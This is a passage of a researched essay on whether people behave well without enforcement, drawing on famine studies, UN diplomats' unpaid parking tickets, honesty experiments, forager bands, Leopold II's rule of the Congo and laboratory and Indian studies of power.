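The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli and later disaster researchers found that survivors of earthquakes, floods and storms often help one another, even when the authorities cannot. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, for example, volunteers brought their own boats from Louisiana to rescue people, through an informal network that had formed during Hurricane Katrina more than a decade earlier. Emergencies therefore do not always make people selfish, though whether crime rises when the police are absent is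 a separate question.

The Ik famine differed from the flood in ways that matter for sharing. The boat owners gave up time and took some risks, but they did not give away food their own children needed to survive, and they came from places the flood had not ruined. A starving village has little to spare, and its neighbours may be starving too.

Losing formal institutions does not explain why the Ik whom Turnbull described reportedly stopped sharing while strangers in Houston helped each other. Those Ik lived near a police station, and the government was handing out some food. The strangers in Houston helped because official rescuers could not reach everyone.

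How much people share also depends on how long a food shortage has lasted. Thomas, Paine and Brenton, drawing on earlier reviews of famines around the world, describe how sharing changes. At first, people often share more than usual and seek help from a wider network. As food runs down, they hide their stores, share mainly with close relatives, and stop helping the poor, the chronically ill and the elderly. In the final stage, even families stop cooperating, and some people abandon or sell their children, though some sharing often continues even then.

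Turnbull's description of the Ik resembles the final stage, which makes his account more plausible. This support is not fully independent, because the sequence relies on the work of the anthropologist Robert Dirks, who also discussed the Ik. The sequence also means that an observer who arrived in the first weeks of a famine could reach the opposite conclusion about the same people.

Broken social ties can also make a famine worse. Peter Walker, writing about traditional responses to famine, reports that people in traditional societies in India traced famine to the failure of support from relatives and the village. If people stop sharing early in a shortage, a household whose crop fails may starve while others still have grain.

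The Ik distinguish an ordinary shortage from a famine. They told Townsend that they share more during the dry season, which they call the "hunger season", when their fields produce nothing and they live on stored and foraged food. But they accept that many people will die in a severe famine, because nobody will have enough to keep others alive.

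## Diplomats' parking fines in New York

How United Nations diplomats parked in Manhattan before late 2002 is a cleaner test of what people do without enforcement than a famine is. The diplomats came from nearly every country and did similar jobs, mostly within a mile of the UN complex. Diplomatic immunity let all of them ignore parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the city's records to compare them in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*.

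### Free parking for 149 countries

Officers could ticket a diplomat's car, but nobody could make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totalling over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance.

If people obey rules only to avoid punishment, diplomats from every country should have collected many tickets. The table shows yearly unpaid tickets per diplomat for 11 of the 149 countries. The corruption score combines surveys of experts and investors. It averages about zero, and higher scores mean more corruption.

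| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Corruption score | Tickets before enforcement | Tickets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 8 | 0.76 | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | 16 | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 69 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Russia | 86 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
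| Germany | 52 | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 16 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 12 | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Nine of the ten worst offending countries had high corruption scores. But Kuwait, the worst, did not, and Colombian diplomats left no tickets unpaid despite considerable corruption at home. The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variance.

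A few extreme countries can distort that figure, so Fisman and Miguel relied mainly on a model of proportional differences that also allowed for the number of diplomats. In this model, moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's is associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. The result hardly changed when they left out Kuwait, and it held when they allowed for national income, region, officials' pay or the number of cars. Individual countries' figures can still be misleading. Chad, which had only two diplomats, came third with 126 tickets per diplomat each year.

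The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more parking tickets they left unpaid, so they did not pick up American habits over time. Fisman and Miguel write that unpaid tickets rose 8.4 percent a month, which would more than double a diplomat's tickets within a year. But their model uses the logarithm of months, so the same estimate implies that doubling the length of a stay adds only about 6 percent.

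The proportional increase was larger for diplomats from less corrupt countries, at about 11 percent per doubling for a country with Norway's corruption score and 4 percent for one with Nigeria's. Fisman and Miguel suggest that living without enforcement partly eroded the norms these diplomats had brought from home. The evidence is weak because these diplomats started with very few tickets, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each diplomat with his or her own earlier record.

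### The city starts taking licence plates

In autumn 2002 the State Department let New York remove the diplomatic plates from cars with about three unpaid tickets, and the city singled out 30 countries to deter the rest. The average country's unpaid tickets fell 98 percent, from about 196 a year to fewer than four. Tickets had already declined after the September 2001 attacks, but the drop in late 2002 was much steeper.

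Before New York threatened to take offending diplomats' license plates, Kuwait's diplomats collected 17 times as many tickets each as Italy's. Afterwards, they collected fewer than Italy's. The diplomats' upbringing and their countries' traditions had not changed in those few weeks, so the threat is by far the most likely explanation. The city government also targeted offenders, whereas players in some cities punished contributors too in the public goods experiments.

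The link between corruption and parking tickets persisted in proportional terms after enforcement. Suppose a diplomat from a corrupt country collects 50 tickets a year and one from a less corrupt country collects 10. If enforcement prevents 98 percent of each diplomat's tickets, they collect 1 and 0.2. The first still collects five times as many, but the gap has shrunk from 40 tickets to less than one. Fisman and Miguel could not estimate precisely how much of the proportional link remained. Within their margin of error, it could have almost disappeared or almost doubled.

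Internalised norms plausibly explain why diplomats behaved so differently when nobody could punish them. Enforcement made most of those differences irrelevant in practice, and it could do so without changing anyone's opinion of parking rules. Fisman and Miguel could not test whether diplomats would have kept parking legally if the penalty had been removed, because it stayed in force for the rest of the period they studied.

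### What the diplomats brought with them

Diplomats are an educated elite, so their behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary Egyptians or Norwegians. Comparisons between countries would also be misleading if corrupt governments gave New York postings to their most corrupt officials. Fisman and Miguel could not test this, but they think it unlikely to matter much because every country looks for diplomats with similar education, experience and English skills.

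A more serious problem is that each country's diplomats work together in a mission, with its own customs and perhaps its own rules. A new arrival might learn from colleagues that nobody pays, or that the ambassador insists on payment. Diplomats from Turkey, Oman, Bahrain and Malaysia often parked illegally but paid many of their fines. The link with corruption remained when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets too, but these cases show that diplomats with few unpaid tickets may still have parked illegally often.

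Fisman and Miguel looked for signs that diplomats feared punishment at home. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, and few were about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner. A former city commissioner for the UN also said that missions rarely, if ever, punished staff over parking in the 1980s. This evidence makes punishment from home a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out quiet pressure from colleagues. Fisman and Miguel accept that the tickets may reflect what a country tolerates more than they reflect a diplomat's personal values. If so, diplomats' behaviour in New York came partly from an informal institution they brought from home.

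Parking is also a minor matter, and someone who parks in a loading zone may still be honest about money. But the pattern was the same for blocking fire hydrants and double-parking on narrow streets, which can do real harm. It also held for tickets issued at night more than five blocks from the UN, so the demands of diplomats' work do not fully explain the violations.

Resentment of the host country might be another motive. In *Cultures of Corruption*, a 2006 version of the study, Fisman and Miguel reported more violations by diplomats from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably. They give this result less weight in the 2007 article because it was based on only 42 countries and did not hold in their main type of model. However, diplomats from countries that received American economic aid left about half as many tickets unpaid as others. Fisman and Miguel attribute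 this to goodwill, though some governments may have worried about losing the aid.

### Lying about a die roll

The parking study could not remove the influence of colleagues, but an experiment on private lying can. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die twice inside a cup and report the first roll. Students earned one unit of money for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six. Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers could not catch individual liars, but they could compare each group's reports with those expected from honest people.

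Students would claim 2.5 units on average if they were all honest and 5 if they all lied as much as possible. If everyone reported whichever of their two rolls paid more, the average would be 3.47. Country averages ranged from 2.96 to 3.96, so students in every country lied to some extent, but far less than they could have.

Gächter and Schulz compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud from 2003, at least eight years before the experiment. Students claimed 3.17 units on average in countries with below-average rule-breaking and 3.53 in the others. In *The science of honesty*, Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) interpret the higher average as a sign that people in societies with more rule-breaking more readily justify bending a rule. Reporting the better of two real rolls may feel less dishonest than inventing a number. The share of students who seemed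 to lie for the maximum payment was unrelated to rule-breaking in their country.

The estimated share of completely honest students ranged from 4 to 87 percent across countries. Only an honest person has reason to report a six, so the estimate is six times the share of students who reported a six. With about 112 students per country, an estimate of 4 percent means that roughly one student reported a six, so the range is less impressive than it looks.

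The students were too young to have caused their country's corruption, which makes it more likely that growing up amid rule-breaking affects private honesty. But they lived in those countries, and other national differences may have affected both the rule-breaking and their honesty. The experiment also tested people acting alone with no risk of punishment, as does most research on honesty, according to Shalvi and colleagues. Lies in ordinary life often involve other people and some chance of getting caught.

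### Lost wallets and unanswered emails

National differences looked far larger in the lost-wallet experiment by Cohn and colleagues, who counted a wallet as reported only if someone emailed its owner. According to TribLive, a news site, Swiss employees reported 74 percent of wallets without money and 79 percent of those with it, while Chinese employees reported 7 and 22 percent. Adding money raised reporting by about as many percentage points in countries with low rates as in those with high rates.

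But someone can keep a wallet safe for its owner without sending an email. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. Only 27.4 percent of owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets, according to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

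Yang and colleagues argued that people in collectivist cultures tend to look after a wallet instead of contacting the owner, and reported higher recovery rates in more collectivist Chinese provinces. Three of the original researchers replied, and set out their analysis in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. Yang and colleagues' statistical model included a separate term for each city and a collectivism score that was the same for everyone in a city. The city terms already contained all the information in the score, so the model could not estimate the score's effect. Changing the baseline city turned the apparent effect from significantly positive to significantly negative. When the three researchers removed the city terms, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

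In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that this was an error, although he would have fixed it with a different type of model. A reader of his blog separately objected that people may be more likely to hand over a wallet when someone comes back and asks for it. Recovery rates might therefore rise in every country, but only China's had been measured.

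The original researchers also defended email as a sign of honesty. In the Chinese replication, 88 percent of wallets came back complete when the employee had emailed, compared with 64 percent when the employee had not. But the second figure also supports their critics, because nearly three-quarters of the employees sent no email. About 46 percent of all the wallets therefore came back complete from employees whom the original experiment would have counted as failing to return them.

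In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai. Each had a code that opened the messaging app WeChat, a more familiar means of contact, and 59.3 percent of finders got in touch. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the original 7 percent, because other details differed and some wallets carried messages encouraging people to report them.

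Email habits can therefore explain much of China's low rate and may affect other countries' positions too, so the original ranking is poor evidence of which nations are most honest. There is better support for the finding that people are more likely to report a wallet if it contains money, because Yang and colleagues also found this in the emails they received.

### How quickly migrants change

Diplomats usually leave after a few years, while migrants may stay for life. Some norms seem to persist even among people who work for the same employer. Fisman and Miguel cite research by Andrea Ichino and Giovanni Maggi, who found that the region of Italy an employee came from predicted absenteeism and misconduct within one Italian bank.

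Most other evidence comes from surveys and suggests that attitudes change slowly. Across 16 Western European countries, the gap between immigrants' and natives' political preferences, including their trust in the national government, is about 40 percent smaller after 20 years of residence. At that proportional rate, the gap would halve in about 27 years.

Immigrants' trust in institutions can rise or fall after they move. *How origin country corruption shapes immigrants' political trust*, from the Indian research institute NCAER, reports that immigrants who have experienced corruption become more trusting when they encounter better institutions abroad. But immigrants in Europe often start with high trust in the police and lose some of it over time, partly because they stop comparing the police with those at home and partly because they experience discrimination. *Too Old to Forget* argues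 that memories of institutions at home affect political trust for several years, and sometimes for life. A change in political trust may also reflect a new opinion of the government without any change in a person's own norms.

Trust in other people is closer to what cooperation with strangers requires. *Immigrants' trust* describes mixed findings on cultural assimilation, in which some groups largely keep their own culture and others adopt that of their new country. Trusting people may also choose to move to trusting places, and surveys seldom begin following migrants before they leave. As *Migration and Trust* points out, this makes it hard to tell whether a place changed its newcomers or attracted people who already fitted in.

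Families may converge more fully over generations. *Trust Assimilation in the United States* estimates that 28 percent of the difference in trust between ancestral countries persists among Americans descended from voluntary immigrants. For example, if 10 percent of people in one ancestral country trust others and 60 percent do in another, the predicted shares among their American descendants are 36 and 50 percent. Its author spent only a few hours on the analysis and considers it too rough to publish.

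## Unchecked power: forager bands, Leopold II and laboratory studies

A ruler with soldiers has far more power than a diplomat who can ignore parking fines. He can take people's land or lives, and his victims may be unable to retaliate. Most people never hold that kind of power. They live in a balance of power, in which nobody can harm the others without risking effective retaliation. Their decency may depend on this balance, as one reader of Berg's proposal to copy prosocial brain algorithms into AI suspected. Small bands of hunter-gatherers put great effort into maintaining it.

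### How forager bands restrain would-be rulers

Chimpanzees and gorillas live in hierarchies, but many nomadic hunter-gatherers have no chief, and nobody can give orders outside their own family. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), argues that these people have the same innate urge to dominate as other apes, but also hate being dominated, so they unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak, acting together, dominate the strong.

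Boehm spent 1981 and 1982 reading published descriptions of hundreds of egalitarian societies, both foragers and settled tribes. In 1993 he published his main results, on 48 societies. The mildest sanctions are criticism and ridicule. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, people mock skilled hunters, and the anthropologist Richard Lee found that fear of group opinion kept the most accomplished men humble. If someone starts giving orders anyway, the others may disobey, shun him or drive him out.

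A band may shun someone over an incident that looks trivial to an outsider. In the Canadian Arctic, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived as an adopted daughter with the Utku, an Inuit band that regarded any anger as dangerous. White sportsmen had ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other. Briggs angrily told them how much the Utku depended on it. For months afterwards people were polite to her but seldom visited, until they learned that she had been angry on their behalf. Her adoptive father later told her he thought she was a leader in her own country. Boehm thinks her offence was partly political, because she had spoken for the whole group without its consent.

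In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm describes capital punishment as the last resort of foraging bands against bullies, thieves and cheats. Lee recorded how a !Kung community joined together to kill /Twi, a man who had already killed three people. Foraging bands have no police, so if nobody dares confront a violent man alone, only a group can stop him.

The equality applies mainly to heads of households, who are usually men, and in many bands husbands dominate their wives. When a visiting scientist refused to believe that the Ona of Tierra del Fuego had no chiefs, an Ona man named Kankoat politely told him that they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." People outside the coalition got less protection from it, as one would expect if equality depends on the power to resist rather than on a general dislike of domination.

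Another anthropologist, Bruce Knauft, noticed that hierarchy seems to have followed a U-shape in human evolution. It was strong among our ape ancestors, very weak among nomadic foragers and strong again soon after people took up farming. If foragers had lost the innate tendency to form hierarchies, the sudden return of hierarchy would be hard to explain. Boehm argues that they never lost it, and that the same human nature can support either a band of equals or a kingdom. If farming is too recent for much genetic change, as Powers and colleagues argue, most of the difference between a band and a kingdom probably comes from their surroundings.

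It is less clear which feature of the surroundings matters most. James Woodburn, who studied foragers in Africa, observed that the most egalitarian groups store little food and share large game widely. These groups have little stored food for anyone to seize, and people with few possessions can walk away from a bully. Foragers on the north-west coast of North America, who stored dried salmon, had nobles and slaves. Coalitions of equals may therefore need favourable economic conditions.

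Boehm reports that other scholars initially resisted his interpretation but now seem to accept it widely. But his evidence comes from recent societies, and early humans may have lived differently. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich support his premise that the urge to dominate survives. They review evidence that people still gain status through aggression and threats as well as skill.

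### Did executions make people less aggressive?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposes that such killings changed human nature. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned. People are much less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, but are very good at planned violence. Wrangham argues that language allowed weaker men to plot against a violent bully and kill him at little risk to themselves. Over perhaps 300,000 years, hot-tempered men left fewer children, and the species became calmer. He calls this self-domestication, because farmers change their animals in a similar way by breeding from the tamest.

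A rough calculation shows that the process could have been fast enough. Suppose that in every generation, bands kill the 1 percent of men with the worst tempers before they have children, and never kill women. Suppose also that genes account for 30 percent of the variation in temper. The average would fall by about 0.004 standard deviations per generation, or by one standard deviation in roughly 250 generations (about 6,000 years). If the killings were only a tenth as effective, perhaps because many of the men were already fathers, the same change would take about 60,000 years.

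Nobody knows how often early humans executed each other, so it is uncertain whether this happened. Wrangham relies partly on anatomy. Compared with earlier humans, our species has a smaller face and less difference between the sexes, and some domesticated animals differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. Critics reply that human faces may have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. The best-known evidence that tameness brings physical changes comes from a Russian experiment on foxes, but Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that those foxes came from fur farms and already had some of the supposed changes when the experiment began. Brian Hare, who also believes that humans domesticated themselves, emphasizes the advantages of being friendly more than executions.

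*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), which Wrangham co-wrote, complicates his idea. The researchers coded punishments in 131 largely non-industrial societies. Damage to a person's reputation was associated with egalitarian societies, while execution was moderately associated with societies divided into social ranks. But the study is not a direct test of Wrangham's idea, because it covered offences such as adultery and cowardice in war, not attempts to dominate the group.

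Boehm similarly hypothesises that group punishment favoured people with enough self-control to avoid it, and that the conscience evolved as a means of self-control. If either he or Wrangham is right, an informal institution helped to shape the brain, and part of what now looks like innate restraint began as fear of punishment by the group. Wrangham's hypothesis concerns only hot temper, though, so it is no reason to expect restraint from someone who can plan harm from a safe distance.

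### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. Between 1885 and 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because one man governed both countries at the same time.

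In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and a constitution. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when he came to the throne, but that was unusually democratic for the period. He twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, and he openly regretted that the constitution limited his power. Yet Bueno de Mesquita judges him an excellent king of Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike, and Leopold supported a huge public works programme in 1886 to reduce unemployment. He also supported an 1889 law that banned work by children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

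The Congo had no parliament. Leopold's private army, the Force Publique, received low pay and large commissions on the rubber it forced villagers to collect. Its men beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. They cut off hands to prove they had killed rebels, and since they earned rewards for hands, they also took them from people who had not rebelled, including children. One soldier told a Danish missionary that his superiors would kill the soldiers if they failed to bring in rubber, but would shorten their service if they brought in plenty of hands. Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold's regime may have killed as many as ten million people. Estimates vary widely because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Many of the dead died of disease and hunger.

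Bueno de Mesquita assumes that all rulers want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as possible, so his explanation does not depend on Leopold's feelings about either people. To stay in power, a ruler must satisfy a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs. He picks them from a larger pool called the selectorate.

Suppose a ruler has 1 million francs, which he can spend either on gifts to his coalition or on a railway worth 20 francs to every inhabitant. If he needs ten supporters, each gets 100,000 francs from the gifts but only 20 from the railway. If he needs 100,000 supporters, the gifts come to 10 francs each, so they prefer the railway. A large selectorate, the pool from which he draws supporters, makes them more loyal, because a supporter who is easily replaced has a lot to lose by backing a rival. The ruler can then pay his coalition less and keep more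 for himself.

Leopold's personality was the same in Brussels and in the Congo, but much else differed. He may have cared about Belgians and not about Africans, whom many Europeans of his time regarded as inferior. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita turns to Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese ruler who took power in the independent Congo in 1965 and held it for 32 years. Like Leopold, Mobutu relied on a small coalition, stole on a vast scale and had many people killed. So a ruler can plunder the Congo without being a racist. But Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu, and racism could help explain why Leopold's rule was much deadlier.

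The transfer of the Congo in 1908 is better evidence on this point. Under international pressure, Leopold gave up the territory to the Belgian government, which governed badly by today's standards but much less brutally than he had. The territory and its people were the same, and there is no reason to think Belgian officials had suddenly lost their racial prejudices, but they had to answer to a parliament, and foreign critics were now watching.

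Distance may also have made cruelty easier. Leopold profited from the Congo without ever setting foot there. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports that people with power feel more responsible for a group when they identify with it strongly, and Leopold had little reason to identify with people he had never met. But distance cannot be essential, because Mobutu lived among the people he robbed.

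Profit is the hardest of these differences to dismiss. Demand for rubber was growing quickly, and slave labour could meet it. Belgium, an industrial country that traded freely with its neighbours, offered no comparable opportunity. Besides removing a restraint, the commissions paid soldiers to be violent.

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo comes closest to showing the real Leopold. This goes too far, because ruling a country where violence was so profitable is no more neutral a test of character than ruling a constitutional monarchy. Belgium's elected politicians deserve much of the credit for its reforms, so those reforms are weak evidence of what Leopold wanted. But the comparison between Belgium and the Congo is strong evidence that a ruler's decent record at home does not predict how he will treat people who cannot remove him.

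### Four explanations for the abuse of power

Leopold's behaviour fits more than one account of why power and abuse go together. Power may change people, for example by dulling their sympathy or making them feel entitled to more. It may reveal differences in character that other people's reactions had kept hidden. Ruthless people may be more likely to seek power and win it. Or power may simply remove a restraint, letting people act safely on wishes they already had.

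All four could be true at once, but they make different predictions about what would happen if a lottery gave people power and then took it away.

| Explanation | When people gain power by lottery | When they lose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | They behave worse, perhaps gradually | The bad behaviour persists for a time |
| Power reveals people | Those with certain traits behave much worse | Those people behave like others again |
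| Ruthless people seek power | Nothing changes on average | Nothing changes on average |
| Power removes restraint | Most people behave worse at once | Most people behave better at once |

In the late 1880s Leopold was supporting public works and child labour laws in Belgium, which suggests that absolute power had not changed his character in general. As a prince he tried to acquire a colony in the Middle East, China, Borneo or India, according to van Beurden, and by 1876 he was hoping for one as profitable as the Dutch East Indies. His wish to exploit a colony therefore seems to have preceded the opportunity. The UN diplomats' sudden change of behaviour in New York also fits the idea of a missing restraint.

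### Giving students real power

Selection cannot explain a change in behaviour when researchers assign power at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that did this with students at a Swiss business school.

In the first, they made 162 of 478 students leaders. Each leader had either one or three anonymous followers in the same room and chose how to divide some money. With one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. Compared with the default, a generous option gave the leader 10 points fewer and the follower 20 more, while a selfish option gave the leader 50 more and the follower 60 fewer. Where there were three followers, they shared that loss of 60. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 points more than the default and their followers 180 fewer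 in total.

The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option.

| | Without the very selfish option | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

No follower in any group could refuse, complain or retaliate. Most leaders with the least power still behaved acceptably, so some people behave well even without fearing retaliation from those who benefit. Fewer than a quarter of the leaders with the most power behaved acceptably.

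The temptation of more money could explain the effect of the extra option, even if power did not change the leaders. Someone may feel bad enough about breaking a norm to turn down an extra 50 points, but not an extra 150. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction as the money received minus *θ* times the amount taken beyond what the norm allows, where *θ* is the discomfort of breaking the norm. They assume that *θ* shrinks as power grows, but the experiment did not measure *θ*.

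The effect of having more followers is harder to explain by temptation. If the leader chose the selfish option, the leader gained 50 points and the followers lost 60 in total, whether there was one follower or three. A leader who gave other people's gains a fixed weight therefore had no more reason to choose it with three followers than with one. But each of the three lost only 20 points, which may have felt less cruel than taking 60 from one person. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing public money, where each taxpayer loses very little.

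In their second experiment, students first said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3 percent named the selfish one, and the researchers told everybody the result. They then appointed 168 leaders for three stages of five rounds each. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third stage those leaders also got the very selfish option.

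Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader should not be selfish. Among them, 47 percent of the leaders whose power stayed low kept to that standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 percent. The first increase, after they got more followers, was only borderline significant, so the more lucrative option seems to have mattered most. For the other leaders, the chance stayed between 13 and 15 percent, which suggests that practice alone did not make people more selfish.

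Students who scored higher on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their scores did not predict who would resist the effect of gaining power. The estimated effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. This fits the idea that power brings out existing differences, though a sample of 72 powerful leaders is small for a statistical model with so many variables. *PsyPost* reported on a later experiment that also linked testosterone to the misuse of power (Dolan 2018).

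The experiments assigned power by chance, so they show that the link between power and selfishness does not come only from ruthless people seeking power. But the researchers never took the power away, so the experiments cannot show whether power changed the leaders or just gave them better opportunities. If the leaders had gone straight back to the default after losing power, opportunity would be the better explanation.

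### Studies of feeling powerful

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles and colleagues, found that power can also make people less selfish, depending on their moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to their view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a situation and made those with a weak one less aware of it.

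*Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2013) proposes a similar mechanism, in which power makes people focus on themselves, follow their own preferences and ignore both good and bad influences. On these accounts, power mainly reveals what someone is like. This seems to conflict with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honest students were as susceptible to power as others. But a general tendency to be honest is not the same as a strong moral identity, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, which may affect people differently from real control over money.

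Many psychologists have studied the feeling of power alone because it is easy to produce. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) introduced the most common method in *From power to action*: participants write about a time when they had power over somebody. In one of their experiments, those who did were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. In another, power made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action helped or harmed others.

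Participants can often guess what the researcher expects when this method is used. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared it with real power in an online study of 1,632 people. Some wrote about having power, and others decided how to distribute lottery tickets among five people. The writing task made participants much more likely to guess the hypothesis. Power slightly increased people's self-reported willingness to take risks, but it had no significant effect when their choices had real consequences. The study was about risk, not selfishness, but it casts doubt on findings that rely on imagined power and answers that had no consequences.

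Other attempts to reproduce the effects of feeling powerful have had mixed results:

- *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that in two of its three preregistered studies, the usual methods did not significantly change even how powerful people felt.
- *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found that feeling powerful may have little or no effect on physical skill, although an earlier study had reported that it improved people's golf and darts.
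- In a 2015 replication that SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes, people who stood in expansive "power poses" reported feeling more powerful, but they took no more risks and their hormones did not change.
- Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, had more success. The writing task worked poorly with online workers who disliked it, but a different method reproduced an earlier finding.

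Researchers have had even less success with primes meant to go unnoticed, such as words about old age that supposedly made people walk more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that theorists have largely abandoned this work. Asking people to write about power is a less hidden method, so those failures do not necessarily apply to it. But DeCelles and colleagues' result would be more convincing if someone replicated it with people who had real power over others.

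### Winners and runners-up in Indian elections

Raymond Fisman, who co-wrote the parking study, has also studied people who hold real power for years. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used the wealth declarations that India requires from candidates for state assemblies. It compared winners with runners-up who stood again at the next election, and so had declared their wealth twice. Both groups had sought power, so greedy people going into politics cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Luck also plays a large part in who wins close elections.

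Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster than those of runners-up, including in close elections. Over a five-year term, that adds up to 16 to 28 percent. The difference was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers, whose official salaries were only slightly higher than those of other members. Current ministers also gained wealth faster than re-elected former ministers whose party was no longer in government, so ministers are probably not just better at making money.

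Other research on India suggests that extra wealth follows particular opportunities. *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) tracked elite civil servants as they changed jobs. The annual growth in the value of their assets was 10 percent higher after a move to an important ministry. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) studied districts that received foreign investment and found abnormal asset growth only among winning politicians who could influence where bureaucrats worked. If power generally corrupted character, politicians without that influence should have become richer too.

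The average may also hide large differences between politicians. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, a separate study of Indian elections, Bhavnani estimated that winners' assets grew 4 to 6 percent a year faster, but that only 4 to 9 percent of winners had gained more than they could have earned legitimately. He calls the results modest and statistically fragile. Politicians report their own wealth and have good reason to hide bribes, so the true share could be higher. But if a minority accounts for most of the gains, the character of the person in office matters as well as the opportunity.

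Monitoring can change who holds power as well as how they use it. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that the share of incumbents who left politics rose by 13 percentage points after India introduced the disclosure rules. The incumbents who stayed were more likely to win, and the researchers suggest that voters saw the departures as a good sign.

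### Rulers who held back

Some rulers have faced few checks and still governed largely for the public. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats with a sense of civic duty. Both faced some restraint, since Lee had to win elections and Deng needed the support of other senior Communists. They are examples of rulers who did not loot their countries, but both abused their power. Lee's government detained critics without trial, and Deng supported the use of the army against protesters in 1989.

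Bueno de Mesquita thinks that such rulers are rare, and that even well-meaning autocrats often have bad ideas about how to help. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted a better life for the poor, but his Great Leap Forward caused a catastrophic famine. If nobody can remove a ruler, he can continue a harmful policy whether or not he intends the harm.

Differences between leaders seem to matter more when there are fewer checks on their power. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined how economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. Because the timing of these deaths was largely random, a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. The effects were strongest in autocracies.

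One possible explanation is Bueno de Mesquita's theory that leaders who depend on a large coalition must act as if they care about the public, whether or not they do, so good and bad people adopt similar policies. New autocrats have a similar incentive for a year or two, while rivals can still overthrow them, and many govern worse once they feel secure. A leader's good record under such pressure is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would govern without it.

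## Violence when police withdraw and when the state orders killing

Ordinary citizens nearly always live within reach of the police, so their good behaviour, like a ruler's, may depend on outside pressure. A few modern cities and states have lost their police almost overnight. Their residents stayed the same, so a sudden change in crime is good evidence of how much crime the police had been preventing.

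### Three places that lost their police

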